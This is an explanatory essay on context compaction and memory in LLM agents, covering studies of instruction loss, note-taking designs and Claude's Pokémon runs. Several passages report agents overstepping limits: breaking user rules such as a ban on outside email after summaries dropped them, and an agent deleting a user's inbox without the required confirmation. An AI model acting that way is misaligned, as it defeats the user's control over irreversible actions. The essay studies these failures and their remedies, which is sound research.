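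The summaries were also very short. They were a tenth as long as the text they replaced, which is not unusual for compaction, but the complete coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, and the part before the cut averaged 2,300 to 5,500. The agent therefore continued from roughly 230 to 550 tokens, at a stage when a deployed coding agent would normally still have its whole history. The office jobs, with 41,000 to 90,000 tokens before the cut, are closer to real use. Their low scores would be the most worrying result if there were more of these jobs and the action limit were looser.

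### How long summaries get

*CompAct-Bench* had to force its summarizers to a fixed length, allowing up to 30 attempts per summary. Without a length requirement, a model tends to write summaries of about the same length whatever it is summarizing. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four open-weight models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-oss-120B.

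| Tokens of history | Average tokens of summary | Summary as share of history |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 15.8% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The summary grew only threefold while the history grew 48-fold. These models are fairly weak by late-2026 standards, but summaries from stronger models also level off in length. *CompAct-Bench* had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6-Sol summarize office histories of about 272,000 characters at several target lengths. The median summary was 12 to 14 percent of the original length, whether the target was 20 percent or 80 percent.

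Summaries can keep a large share of the useful information in a small share of the tokens, but there is direct evidence that they lose important details as the history grows. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a user's instruction in agent histories of different lengths and checked whether it reached the summary. At 10,000 tokens, up to about 90 percent of the instructions survived. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight summarizer retained about 36 percent, although the summaries were nearly the same length as those at 10,000.

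Summaries of the same history also vary by chance. Cim and colleagues summarized the same history ten times with the same prompt. For a history of about 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 20 and 34 percent of the mean, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens it was between 43 and 172 percent, and the contents of the ten summaries also differed more. Two runs of the same agent may therefore differ in whether the refund rule survives.

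Cim and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt hardly affects the length of a summary, but their own figures for gpt-oss-120B do not fit this well. When they asked for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one, its length rose four- to fivefold, from 0.79 to 4.16 percent of the history on one set of questions and from 0.92 to 4.05 percent on another. Even the detailed summaries were about 96 percent shorter than the history, so a developer who wants a much longer summary needs some other method.

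One method divides the history into blocks, summarizes them in parallel, each with all the earlier text in view, and then joins the results. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B's combined summary was 12 to 34 percent as long as the history. Smaller blocks gave longer summaries, and the models answered more questions correctly from them. But any longer summary leaves less room in the context, so the next compaction comes sooner.

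### Thirty rewrites

Suppose each compaction preserves a given fact with probability 0.98, independently of earlier compactions. The probability that the fact survives n compactions is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 0.55 for 30 compactions and about 0.04 for the 154 in the earlier example. To have a 95 percent chance of surviving all 154, a fact would need a survival probability of about 0.9997 per compaction.

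The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the long-run result depends heavily on it. If half of the facts always survive and the other half survive each compaction with probability 0.96, the first compaction still preserves 98 percent of them, so a test of one compaction could not distinguish this case from the previous one. But after 30 compactions 65 percent remain, and after 154 about half do.

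The simple calculation probably overstates the loss in some ways and understates it in others. Facts that have survived one summary should be more likely to survive the next, because a clearly stated fact is easy to copy. The agent can also bring a fact back into the recent history by using it or looking it up again. In the real coding histories that Wang and colleagues examined, agents sometimes restated an instruction as they worked, which gave the summarizer a more recent copy. But the previous summary usually sits at the beginning of the new history. In most of their tests, summarizers lost instructions more often from the beginning than from the end, where the request for a summary comes.

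There is little experimental evidence on how losses accumulate. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still obeyed a rule after repeated compaction. They broke it in none of the runs without compaction and in 78 percent after four rounds. The problem can therefore get much worse with repetition, but the test measured only what the agents did, not how often the rule survived each summary, and an agent that has lost a rule may still obey it by chance. By contrast, the coding model described in the previous section solved as many bugs with up to three compactions as with none. Code may be a favourable case, since the files preserve much of the work however often the harness rewrites the summary.

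### Instructions that disappear

Rules are especially easy to lose, because a summary can omit them and still describe the work accurately and let the agent continue. In the main experiment of *Governance Decay*, seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary tasks, the user asked for something the rule forbade. With the rule in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of the runs. With no rule at all, they did what the user asked in 47 percent.

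Chen then tested the cause more directly than *CompAct-Bench* could. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had its full history, but did so 60 percent of the time when it had a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. Similarly, agents in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) committed no violations with the full context or with a summary that kept the constraints, but violated them in 87 percent of cases when the summary left them out. That experiment used four domains that had already produced many violations, so 87 percent is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

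Whether the agent broke the rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 53 percent of the time when it worked from summaries written by a DeepSeek model, but 7 percent of the time when it worked from its own. A developer who tests how well an agent follows instructions but doesn't test its summarizer could easily miss this problem.

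Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing personal data. Rules in the system message, which harnesses normally preserve, were unaffected, while violations rose by 50 points for rules that the user gave during the conversation. The refund rule is vulnerable because it is company-specific and came from the user.

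When Chen limited summaries to 300 words, 88 percent of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7 percent of runs. With a 15-word limit, only 23 percent survived and violations rose to 28 percent of runs. Chen used severe compaction on short histories, so the size of the effect is hard to generalize to deployed agents.

Wang and colleagues used longer histories and a wider range of instructions, including style preferences and requirements to check something before answering. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions they planted appeared in the summary. Marking an instruction as important helped, but even the best open-weight summarizer kept marked instructions less than 40 percent of the time in agent histories.

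Some of the test histories are rather artificial. The longest chats join an average of 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as having lapsed by the last. But retention was also low in research histories from a single continuous run. No summarizer preserved the instruction in more than 28.6 percent of the 126 cases where it came from a real software issue.

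An incident that Business Insider reported in February 2026 prompted the study by Wang and colleagues. Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and had then watched it delete her inbox. To test whether compaction could cause this, the researchers asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything.

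The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The scripted message could be partly responsible, since an agent might take "continue" as permission even with its full history. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the summaries that kept the instruction with those that lost it. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). This cannot establish what happened in Yue's inbox, but it makes a dropped instruction a plausible explanation.

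A fairly simple remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of instructions, which the harness added after each compaction. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent.

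Chen got a similar result by exempting the rules from compaction and restoring them word for word, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero, and the agents still completed 99 percent of the permitted actions. Both methods work only for instructions that someone can identify and quote. A list that only grows would also keep instructions the user has since withdrawn, so it needs a way to remove them.

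### Goals that change

Restoring a lost instruction may not be enough if the summary has also changed the task. In one of the inbox sessions, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of the 100 sessions. The summaries were unchanged, so one likely reason is that some still presented deletion as the task.

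In *CompAct-Bench*, about a quarter of the failed runs followed a summary that had changed or lost a goal or constraint. These errors share one label, so the figure doesn't show how often the goal itself changed. The original wording was still in the context in all of these runs, which shows that a summary can mislead the agent about its task even when the original is available.

An agent can also inherit a changed goal from its own earlier work. The school question asked only for a town whose history went back to the second half of the nineteenth century, but before compaction the agent had added "gold rush town" to one search and repeated it in many others. All twelve summaries included the gold rush as though it were part of the question. After compaction, most of the runs settled on a school in Charters Towers, an Australian gold-rush town, even though that school came from a merger of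 three schools and the question described a merger of two. In Gemini's Pokémon run, the agent looked for an item called TEA because of a similar false requirement, although its version of the game did not contain the item.

The summarizers took the gold rush from the history, where the words first appeared in one of the agent's own searches. An agent with the full history could have seen that, but a summary that lists the words among the clues hides their origin. The original run, which had its full history, also kept searching gold-mining towns for a long time. It found the right school, in a South African mining town, after 31 more actions.

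## How agents write, read and discard notes

A note can preserve the refund rule through compaction, but the rule affects the monthly totals only if the agent finds the note in a later session, understands it and acts on it. A developer has to check the agent's files and tool-call log to find out which step failed.

### Deciding what to record

If the refund rule isn't in any file, the agent either never recorded it or later deleted it. Writing everything down would prevent the omission, but any model reading the notes would then have to find the rule among hundreds of lines.

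How many notes are too many depends on the model. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), agents extracted short lessons from their earlier runs and merged them into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points when it received all 191 guidelines, and the researchers found that a strong model keeps improving as it receives more.

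Stronger models may also choose better things to record. In the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lance Martin of Anthropic describes giving several Claude models a series of questions about a database and letting them save notes in between. The more capable models scored higher, and he noticed that they saved lessons for future sessions, while weaker ones saved single facts. The more capable models would probably have scored higher without notes too, so the scores alone don't establish that their notes were better.

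### Writing for a reader without the context

A person's reminder can be short because it only has to bring back something the person already knows. After a reset, the agent knows nothing about the situation in which it wrote the note, so the note has to describe it. For example, an agent playing an adventure game might write "door is blocked, try the other way". This is clear while the agent is standing at the door. Two compactions later, the agent can't tell which door or which way it meant, how often it tried, or whether it saw an obstacle or only assumed one. It might then avoid a different door, or keep avoiding the original one long after it has opened.

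A more useful version would be:

```
Place: mill cellar, north door at (12, 4)
Time: action 3,180, no keys found yet
Observation: pressed up three times, position unchanged, no message
Inference: the door is locked (not tested)
Next: east corridor from (15, 9), not yet explored
Refuted if: the door opens without a key. Press up once on the next visit.
```

The place lets the agent match the note to what it sees, and the time shows that the note was written before the agent picked up any key it now carries. The note separates the observation from the inference that the door was locked because the observation remains true even if the inference is wrong. For example, another character may have been standing in the doorway. The last line gives the agent a test that takes one action.

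The note is also about ten times as long, so a 2,000-token file would hold roughly 20 like it, compared with 200 of the short ones. The agent should save the full form for facts where a mistake would cause serious problems. A shorter note is enough for the refund rule: "User's decision: refunds count as negative spending, not income. Not in the code yet."

A note can also point to its evidence, such as the log entries for the three failed attempts. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) builds such pointers into the index of an agent's memory. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the harness presents records of past runs as evidence and advice drawn from them as guidance, under separate headings.

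Notes most need the line about refutation when they record facts that can change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) followed the files that agents wrote while playing puzzle games without instructions. In one game, the action that brought two markers together on level 4 had the opposite effect on level 5, and the effect reversed again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agents started level 5 as if the action still worked as it had on level 4. They then noted the new effect as a fact about level 5, but none of them noted that the effect needed testing on every level.

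In two of the three runs, the agents instead fixed the problem in their scripts by making the direction a value they had to supply each time. On level 6, those agents tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The third agent had stored the direction as a fixed value, and it repeated the mistake.

Martin warns that performance drops when developers prescribe which types of memory a model must save, though he gives no figures. It may be safer to explain to the agent what a later reader of its notes will lack than to impose a form like the one above on every note.

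### Filing, finding and using

The agents that Wu and colleagues studied organized their notes in three ways. Claude Opus 5 kept one file per game with a section for each level, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate file for each level, and a smaller Qwen model mostly used its own turn numbers as headings. Turn numbers are easy to assign, but an agent looking for its notes on level 4 probably can't tell that they are under turn 212.

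An agent can also trust a guess too much because of where it filed it in its notes. An earlier agent by the same researchers inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as established from then on. This kind of error appears in the tool calls as a missing test, because the agent has no reason to check something its notes list as confirmed.

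An agent won't look for a note it doesn't know exists, a failure that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness". The record of the run then contains no call that opens the note. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted how often a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, stored something in a file, read it back and used it, excluding the handoff that the harness required at every reset. The model did all three in 8.0 percent of runs during the first quarter of training and 20.9 percent during the last. Some of the remaining runs may not have needed a note, and larger models may behave differently.

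An agent can read a note without using it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested this by making controlled changes to the stored experience that agents received. The agents consistently relied on full records of earlier runs, but they often overlooked or misread condensed versions. One cause was that the condensed text was too vague, which is a reason to write longer, more specific notes. Another was that the models already knew enough to do some of the tasks, in which case ignoring the note does no harm.

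### Correcting and deleting

Agents often correct a note by adding to it. In its notes on one game, Claude Opus 5 at first correctly described the player's piece as two cells. It later added a section titled "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" that changed this to one cell, and eighty actions after that it added a "MAJOR REVISION" that changed it back. It left both descriptions in the file, 65 lines apart, and marked neither as withdrawn. An agent that reads only part of such a file may act on whichever version it sees. In this run, the agent still cleared all 183 levels because it could check a complete log of the game saved by the harness.

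Rewriting the notes removes contradictions but can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that models don't reliably turn past episodes into stable general lessons. Agents that could choose to keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept them, and outperformed agents that had to merge. But an agent that has to read all its records can't keep everything indefinitely.

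Anthropic has tried using a separate process, which Martin calls dreaming, to compare an agent's notes with records of earlier sessions and correct the errors it finds. In a Pokémon test, an incorrect note about the agent's location led it through a trapdoor in five runs out of five. After dreaming corrected the note, the agent avoided the trapdoor. Martin presents this as an anecdote, but it illustrates how an error saved in notes can recur more reliably than a new one. The correction depends on having the old sessions, since nothing in the note itself shows that it is wrong.

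Unless the harness keeps old versions of the file, an outside observer can't tell whether a useful note was deleted or never written. A note about a switch in Claude's Pokémon runs is one example. Deletion is much safer when the evidence survives elsewhere. The agents studied by Wu and colleagues abandoned 74 percent of the scripts they had written before a change of level, but this did little harm because they could reconstruct the contents from the log.

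### MemGPT and its successors

The idea of letting a model manage its own notes goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which treated the context like a computer's fast memory and external storage like its disk. An operating system moves data between the two so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. Similarly, *MemGPT* gave the model functions for moving text between its context and external storage.

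MemGPT's context contained fixed instructions, a block of key facts the model could edit, and a queue of recent messages that began with a summary of older ones. When the context was about 70 percent full, the harness warned the model to save anything important. When it was full, the harness removed a large batch of old messages and updated the summary. The harness also stored every message in a database the model could search, and a second database held longer texts.

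GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1 percent of questions about earlier conversations with a summary and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. Since MemGPT could search the complete conversations, this result is mainly evidence for keeping the original text and is weaker evidence for the editable block. When searching a large document collection, the model often stopped before the last page of results, although the document it needed was frequently outside the first dozen.

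MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and Letta's coding agent now keeps its memory in files under version control. Other systems use databases, and *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) distinguishes those such as Mem0, which retrieve facts by similarity of meaning, from those that connect facts in a graph. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, like MemGPT, keeps a searchable history, in the form of a permanent log of each session that the model can consult after compaction.

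### What four designs cost

In the earlier example, a task takes 10,000 actions, each action adds 2,000 tokens, and compaction happens about every 65 actions. The token figures below are illustrative.

| Design | Tokens | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capped file, always in context | 2,000 at every call | Finding | Deciding and deleting, because each new note displaces an old one |
| A directory of files, opened when needed | 500 at every call for the file names, plus 2,000 for each open file | Filing, keeping detail | Finding, because the agent has to open the right file |
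| A structured store with retrieval | 200 per search, plus the cost of extracting facts | Finding one fact among thousands | Wording and correcting, because extraction separates facts from their circumstances |
| A complete log searched by code | None for deciding what to write, about 1,000 per search | Deciding and wording | Finding and interpreting |

The capped file adds 20 million tokens of reading over the whole task, or about 20 dollars at GPT-6 Astra's price for cached input. That is a small price for not losing a rule like the one about refunds. A directory saves money mainly on the files the agent doesn't open, because a file stays in the context once opened. Opening the same file after every compaction costs almost as much as keeping it in the context all the time.

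A structured store requires most of its processing before the first search. A model has to read the 20 million tokens of history, extract the facts and write them down. *Agent Memory* (2026) finds that reducing a history to separate facts makes later prompts much shorter but takes orders of magnitude more processing to set up. Graphs make related facts easier to find but need more storage and indexing.

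### Ordinary files against special memory tools

Luo and colleagues compared several of these designs on 512 long tasks in shopping, coding, research and machine learning. All the agents used Qwen3.5-4B, some without further training and others after reinforcement learning with a particular kind of memory.

| Memory | Trained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | No | 17.4% |
| Letta Code | No | 17.8% |
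| Mem0 | No | 19.7% |
| Six special memory tools | Yes | 25.3% |
| Summaries (CompactionRL) | Yes | 48.0% |
| Ordinary files | Yes | 54.4% |

Without training, the choice of memory made little difference, and the two-point gap on 512 tasks could easily be chance. After training, files worked best. The researchers suggest this is because the model had already seen many file commands, whereas the special tools were new to it. It used those tools in only 53 of 261,941 replies and never stored something, retrieved it and then used it.

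On the coding tasks, however, the agent with the special tools scored 26.6 percent, the same as the agent trained with files. Because it hardly used its memory, much of the improvement in coding probably came from practice at the tasks rather than from notes. The evidence in favor of files therefore comes from the other three kinds of task.

In the follow-up by Luo, Mao and colleagues, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the harness cleared the context and gave the agent only the path to its handoff file, which it had to open itself. During training, a larger model scored every token the small model wrote, including the notes. The small model's average rose from 45.3 to 64.6 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the best of the other memory systems trained the same way. With that system, the model had to rewrite its memory at every step and completed no tasks until the researchers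 gave it worked examples.

Comparisons between the two studies need care because the researchers revised the scoring and the format of the tools before the second. The same untrained model completed 11.6 percent of the shopping tasks in the first study and 77.3 percent in the second. Such changes can evidently affect results more than the choice between files and a database.

### PRO-LONG: keeping everything and searching it with code

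Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, removed the decision about what to record. Their harness adds every action and its result to a text file, which can grow to more than 300,000 lines. An entry contains something like this:

```
Action 412, level 3, attempt 2, score 2
Plan: push the left block onto the switch
Action taken: left
Board after the action: 64 lines of 64 characters
```

The agent never has to read the whole file. It can use grep, which finds lines that match a pattern, to list every score change and so find the actions that completed a level. It can also write its current theory of the game as a Python program, replay the recorded actions through it, and compare the predicted boards with the real ones. A mismatch means the theory is wrong, which the agent couldn't test automatically if its notes were in prose.

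The researchers tested the same coding agents with and without the log on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents without the log could still save notes and other files. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, with a mean of 18.0. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0 to 41.2 percent. A harness built specially for these games reached 45.1 percent with the same model, but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

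The log was of little use without good tools for searching it. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1 percent, no better than the agent without a log. Adding grep raised this to 27.2 percent, Python to 38.3, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2. The agent also used Python to simulate games and plan routes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better memory from that of better calculation. Agents did worse when the log kept only the last 25 actions, which suggests that the history itself mattered.

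Another test measured how much the agents' own notes contributed. After every call, the harness deleted all the files the agent had written. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 41.2 to 40.7 percent with the log, but from 24.0 to 19.9 percent without it. The agent without a log had used 59 percent of its tool calls to write and navigate files, but these notes raised its score by only about four points. They might have helped more with a smaller context, since the context still held some of the earlier boards.

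The log also made early compaction less harmful. When the researchers lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3 percent with the log, slightly above its usual result, though the difference could be due to chance. Without the log, its score fell. The smaller context cut the tokens the model read per game from 46.4 million to 24.3 million, but the cost stayed about the same because the harness could reuse less of the cached text.

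The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In the game with the two markers, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. Where the board showed nearly everything, both agents did well. These games also suit the method unusually well, because every observation has the same format and a short program can read it. A history of web pages, error messages and conversations would be harder to search.

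A complete log would contain the user's answer about refunds, but something would still have to prompt the budget agent to search for it. A standing instruction to list all the user's messages after each reset would serve much the same purpose as the separate list of instructions that Wang and colleagues kept. Listing the messages would use only a few hundred tokens unless the user had written a great deal.

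## Claude's Pokémon runs

In the public Pokémon runs, Claude had to work from its own notes for weeks or months at a time. In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, the player travels through a region of towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges from gym leaders, and finally beats a group of champions. People who log their playing times take about 26 hours on average to finish the game.

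David Hershey of Anthropic began connecting Claude models to Pokémon in June 2024. He began livestreaming the project publicly after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The stream showed Claude's reasoning beside the game, and most public information about the runs comes from viewers. Their reports are detailed but favour memorable episodes, and some are recollections from months later.

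### The harness

Hershey described the harness in an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). Claude had three tools. The first pressed the Game Boy's buttons. Claude was bad at judging where its character stood relative to a target, so the second tool, Navigator, moved the character to a spot Claude pointed to on the current screen. The third edited the knowledge base, notes that Claude wrote and arranged as it liked. After each action, the harness returned a screenshot and a little data from the game's memory, such as the current location.

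The knowledge base was always in the context, so Claude never had to find or open its notes. After every 30 actions, Claude summarized the rest of its history, and the summary replaced it. Hershey said Claude had taken 16,884 actions in about three days. That is around 235 an hour, so the harness compacted the history roughly every eight minutes.

*How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, Summify's machine-written summary of another interview with Hershey, gives a limit of 30 messages of history. This doesn't quite match his own account, because an action normally takes two messages, a tool call and its result. The summary also gives a cap of 8,000 tokens for the knowledge base, within contexts of up to about 100,000 tokens. The cap is less certain than the other limits, since Hershey mentioned no size when he described the knowledge base to MLOps Community. If it is right, Claude's long-term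 record took up at most about 8% of the largest contexts, and the last few minutes of play filled most of the rest.

In early versions, a second Claude checked the knowledge base after each summary and told the first Claude to fix any contradictions, gaps or outdated entries.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels, which the player crosses on the way to the second badge. In the first full public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get out of it. At the pace Hershey reported, that is about 18,000 actions and 600 summaries. (Some viewers count a short test as the first run, so their numbering is one higher.)

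Viewers saw Claude test the same walls repeatedly. At one point it wrote in its notes that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern wall, but it still tried the wall each time it came back. The harness included that note in every call, so Claude still had the information, and the failure was mainly one of strategy. One viewer's explanation is that Claude never became impatient, so even a long record of failure didn't lead it to try something new.

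The notes may also have misled Claude, which tended to return to places they mentioned often. Once, after reaching a ladder it had rarely found before, it went straight back to another ladder it had seen hundreds of times to check whether that one led anywhere. A log of past activity contains the most detail about places the agent has already searched. A list of untried exits would have been more useful for exploring a cave.

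The first run ended in Cerulean City, the town beyond the cave, after about 35,000 actions. Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill to continue. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and suggested that the game might be broken. By the end, its knowledge base reportedly consisted almost entirely of false claims about its progress and how to continue, and Claude kept searching the city's southern wall. The stream's administrator polled viewers on whether to reset, then abandoned the run.

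The original problem was a missed step in the plot, not the false notes. But the notes were in the context at every call, and they gave Claude reasons to stay at the wall. It is hard to know how much a clean knowledge base would have helped, because Claude could get stuck in the same city without any false notes, apparently through poor spatial reasoning. GamesRadar reported that Claude once spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, got out through a house, and then jumped down a ledge that trapped it in the city again.

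### Losing on purpose

In the next run, Claude's team lost a battle in the Mt. Moon area. The game sent the player back to a Pokémon Center on the near side of the cave, as it does after a defeat. Claude wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave, added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the route. The error was harder to notice because the roads on both sides of the cave are called Route 4.

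From then on, whenever Claude was in the cave, it assumed that it had wandered backwards. The quickest way out was to let all its Pokémon faint, which would return it to the Pokémon Center. It believed it could walk straight to Cerulean City from there. It wrote this plan in a document called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and followed that document over its other notes. So even when Claude was close to the real exit, it would lose on purpose and start again from the entrance.

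The strategy made sense given what Claude believed, but the belief came from a single false entry about its own past. Claude had misread the defeat, and the entry recording that mistake stayed in the knowledge base through every summary. Deleting the route notes made the mistake harder to correct, because they were the record most likely to show that Claude had never reached the other side.

Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, which includes an interview with Hershey, describes the deliberate fainting as one of Claude's more novel solutions for escaping Mt. Moon. Fainting got Claude out of the cave, but on the wrong side. The viewers' account is more convincing because it also explains why Claude fainted deliberately more than once and why it took about 69 hours to get through the area.

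The critic at first strongly agreed with Claude's mistaken belief that it had beaten Mt. Moon. Later the critic helped solve the problem by recognizing that Claude was in a loop. Claude then decided to go through the cave and reached Cerulean City. A reviewer that sees only the agent's notes has no independent evidence that a statement in them is false, but it can still notice that the agent isn't making progress.

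### Opus 4.5 and the things it didn't see

The next four Claude models on the stream reached the same obstacles faster but got no further. Opus 4.5, which started in late 2025, got further, and viewers thought it was much better at using its notes. Earlier models had seldom seemed to consult theirs. Opus 4.5 could usually keep track of the last 15 minutes or so, and once it had written down how to do something, it could do it again. It took about 1,000 steps, or passes through the agent loop, to get through Mt. Moon. It also recognized doors and buildings much more reliably, so its notes don't account for all of the improvement.

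Hershey had also changed the harness to mark arrow tiles, which carry the player across some floors, as obstructions, and to wait for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. Both changes made it somewhat easier to get through the Team Rocket Hideout, where earlier models had got stuck for months.

Opus 4.5 still spent enormous amounts of time in a few places.

| Place | Steps | What held Claude up |
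|---|---|---|
| Outside Erika's gym | About 8,000 | A tree it could cut down |
| Team Rocket Hideout | About 9,000 | Arrow tiles to its left |
| Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 | A key on the floor |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | Switches that move barriers |

To tell whether memory caused a failure, it helps to check whether Claude's context or notes already contained the fact it needed. At the gym, better notes would have added no new information, because Claude knew that it had to use CUT, a move that removes certain trees, and the tree was on the screen as it walked by. It still circled the building for about four days looking for an open path and even tried to cut through the roof.

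Claude eventually left to finish the Team Rocket Hideout. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. This may have been luck, or the failed search may have kept Claude looking for open paths until it was no longer in Claude's recent history.

In the hideout, the only way forward began with two arrow tiles on Claude's left, while its goal was to the right. It stood at that spot dozens of times, and viewers thought it noticed the arrows fewer than five times. Opus 4.5 seemed to see worst when it believed it was close to its goal. It also mistook a grey wall for an elevator after hours of looking for one.

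Silph Co. is an office tower where the player needs a key card to open the doors. The card lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The harness labeled the spot as containing an item or a character, but Claude had decided that items on the ground were worthless and usually failed to see them. When it did notice the card, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character.

Claude spent weeks rechecking the floors, so its notes on the search were clearly poor. The poor notes made the search longer but didn't cause it to fail, because even with a perfect record Claude could have visited every floor once and still left without the card. It picked the card up on one visit, and viewers couldn't tell why.

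Good notes helped Claude in the Safari Zone, which came next. Claude searched the area systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps, though viewers had expected it to be a serious barrier. It made a planning mistake by leaving behind a set of gold teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Much later, Claude realized it needed Strength, went back, and used its notes to find the teeth quickly.

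In the Cinnabar Mansion, memory and reasoning are harder to separate. Pressing a switch there changes which barriers block the way, so a note that the north passage is closed may be true only until the next press. Claude couldn't connect its presses with the barriers, and it kept writing down wrong conclusions. It needed to record the switch settings with each observation, much like the time and place in the door note described earlier. But it would have had to suspect that the settings mattered before choosing to record them, and it may not have suspected this.

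Claude had taken 230,000 steps by the time it was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, with about 70 percent of them in Silph Co. and the mansion. In Victory Road the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, but Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks later, and the run started again with the new model.

### Opus 4.6 and the deleted note

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, whereas Opus 4.5 had needed around 200,000. It probably kept better notes than earlier models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes how the much older Sonnet 3.5 used its memory folder as a transcript, recording what characters said instead of what mattered. By its 14,000th step, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and two of its 31 files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon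 run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, gives Anthropic's result for Opus 4.6, which after the same number of steps had won three badges and had ten files sorted into directories, including a list of lessons from its own failures. A model that sees and plans better also has more worth writing down, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the notes helped.

Opus 4.6 then spent months on the boulder puzzles. Viewers disagree about why. According to one account, it couldn't see the switches either, and it solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Each later puzzle had more tiles to try, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

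Another viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 often did notice that the tile looked different, but took it for an item or decoration and then ignored it. Sometimes it guessed correctly and pushed the boulder there on purpose. The viewer believes Claude once made a note of what the switches look like. The note helped with the following puzzles until Claude deleted it while cleaning up its files.

If that recollection is right, the deletion was a true memory failure and a serious one, because the description of the switch would have applied to every remaining puzzle. Claude lost its screenshots each time the harness compacted the history, so it had only written descriptions to help it recognize the next switch. In the terms of the previous section, Claude recorded, found and used the note, but then failed at deciding what to keep.

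Still, the note could help only because Claude could see the tile. Even without the note, a player who has to push a boulder onto something should first try the one tile that looks different. Claude sometimes thought of this, but then got distracted by a ladder or some other feature and went back to testing positions more or less at random. On this account, the problem looked like poor vision but was partly poor strategy, and losing the note made it last longer.

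Several Claude models used a move called DIG when they were confused or desperate. DIG takes the player straight out of a cave, and leaving resets the boulder puzzles. Compaction didn't affect boulders already on their switches, because their positions were part of the environment state, but DIG erased that progress. Claude could then redo a puzzle quickly only if its notes contained the solution.

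### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026, a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue using a harness that gave it more help. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road, and the viewers who wrote about the run consider this the decisive improvement.

Claude was also lucky not to have the move DIG. When it found the item that teaches DIG, none of the Pokémon in its team could learn the move, and Claude later threw the item away to make room. One viewer argues that DIG would only have wasted time in this run, because Claude's notes on the puzzles were now good enough for it to repeat each solution efficiently. Claude solved each puzzle several times, sometimes without needing to.

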